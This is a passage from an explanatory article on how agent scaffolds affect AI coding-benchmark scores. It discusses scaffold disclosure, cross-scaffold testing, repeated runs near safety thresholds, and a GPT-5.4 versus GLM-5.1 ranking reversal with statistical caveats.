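| Context | Window size, compaction, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, with summaries of older steps and retrieval of five relevant ones |
| Scheduling | Control loop, retries, delegation, stopping rule | Three tries for a failed call, and a return to an earlier state if needed |
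| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs and ten saved states |
| Verification | Tests, self-checks, checks on the final patch | Self-checks, output checks and detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions and points that need human approval | A list of permitted actions |

A reader comparing two of these cards could see, for instance, that only one agent had network access and might have copied its answers. The card covers only the scaffold, so the reader also needs the model version, reasoning setting, number of runs and cost. Disclosing the scaffold does not make two scores comparable, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it may not stop a developer from choosing a scaffold that makes its model look better.

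They therefore also recommend testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with the tasks, environment, grading and stopping rules held constant. Researchers would report how much of the variance comes from each source and how often the models' ranking reverses. A count of reversals means little without the margins between the models' scores. Zhang and colleagues cite a search tool that reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The tool raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points, so if both models used it, their scores must have been within about a tenth of a point of each other.

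ARC Prize takes a simpler approach to disclosure, reporting separate Standard and Provider Adapter scores, each with its cost. The Standard score is suited to comparing models under equal conditions. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer could get by using the developer's memory features, although the adapter is not a finished product.

Repeated runs matter most near a safety threshold. METR's protocol gives the example of a developer who must be 95% confident that a model is below the threshold. If the confidence interval after one run of every task includes the threshold, the developer must either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above it. A developer who keeps adding runs until the interval falls below the threshold has several chances to get that result by luck, so the calculation has to correct for this.

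One objection to judging a model separately from its scaffold is that the separation is artificial, since users only ever use the whole agent. The objection is stronger when a developer trains a model together with its own software, because a common scaffold then tests a combination that few people use. Zhang and colleagues agree that the whole agent is what matters in use and that a better scaffold is a real improvement, but they reply that a ranking of models is a claim about the models alone. A leaderboard could avoid the problem by ranking agent systems and naming both the model and the scaffold. But a company choosing a model for its own scaffold would still need a comparison of the models alone, as would a safety evaluator worried about scaffolds that don't exist yet.

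### A reversed ranking

Two models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment swapped ranks between the minimal and full scaffolds. The table shows their scores and the total cost of the runs.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% ($34.19) | 63.5% ($23.05) |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% ($12.54) | 65.5% ($21.39) |

GPT-5.4 leads by 2.5 points in the minimal scaffold, and GLM-5.1 leads by 2.0 in the full one. Averaged over the two scaffolds, they differ by 0.25 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured enough variation between reruns that chance could produce a gap of three to eight points between two such scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either model is better under equal conditions.

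The results support the claim that both models solve more of these tasks in the full scaffold than in the minimal one. They don't show that GLM-5.1 benefits more from a good scaffold. It gained 13.0 points and GPT-5.4 gained 8.5, but chance could explain the 4.5-point difference unless reruns varied unusually little.

A buyer learns little from these scores because neither scaffold is a product, but the costs are more informative. GLM-5.1 cost about a third as much as GPT-5.4 in the minimal scaffold but nearly the same in the full one, so a buyer cannot assume that GLM-5.1 would be much cheaper in other software.

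A safety evaluator can conclude from these scores that the models can solve at least about 64% and 66% of these tasks. GPT-5.4's limit is probably well above its score here, since it scored higher in Lin and colleagues' bash-only scaffold. To estimate the models' limits more closely, the evaluator would have to tune a scaffold for each model and test both models on new tasks.

Finding out which model is better in the full scaffold would take a much larger test. By Miller's formula, a two-point margin of error on the difference between their scores would require about 4,400 tasks with one attempt each, nearly nine times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. Comparing the models task by task, with repeated runs, would require fewer tasks.
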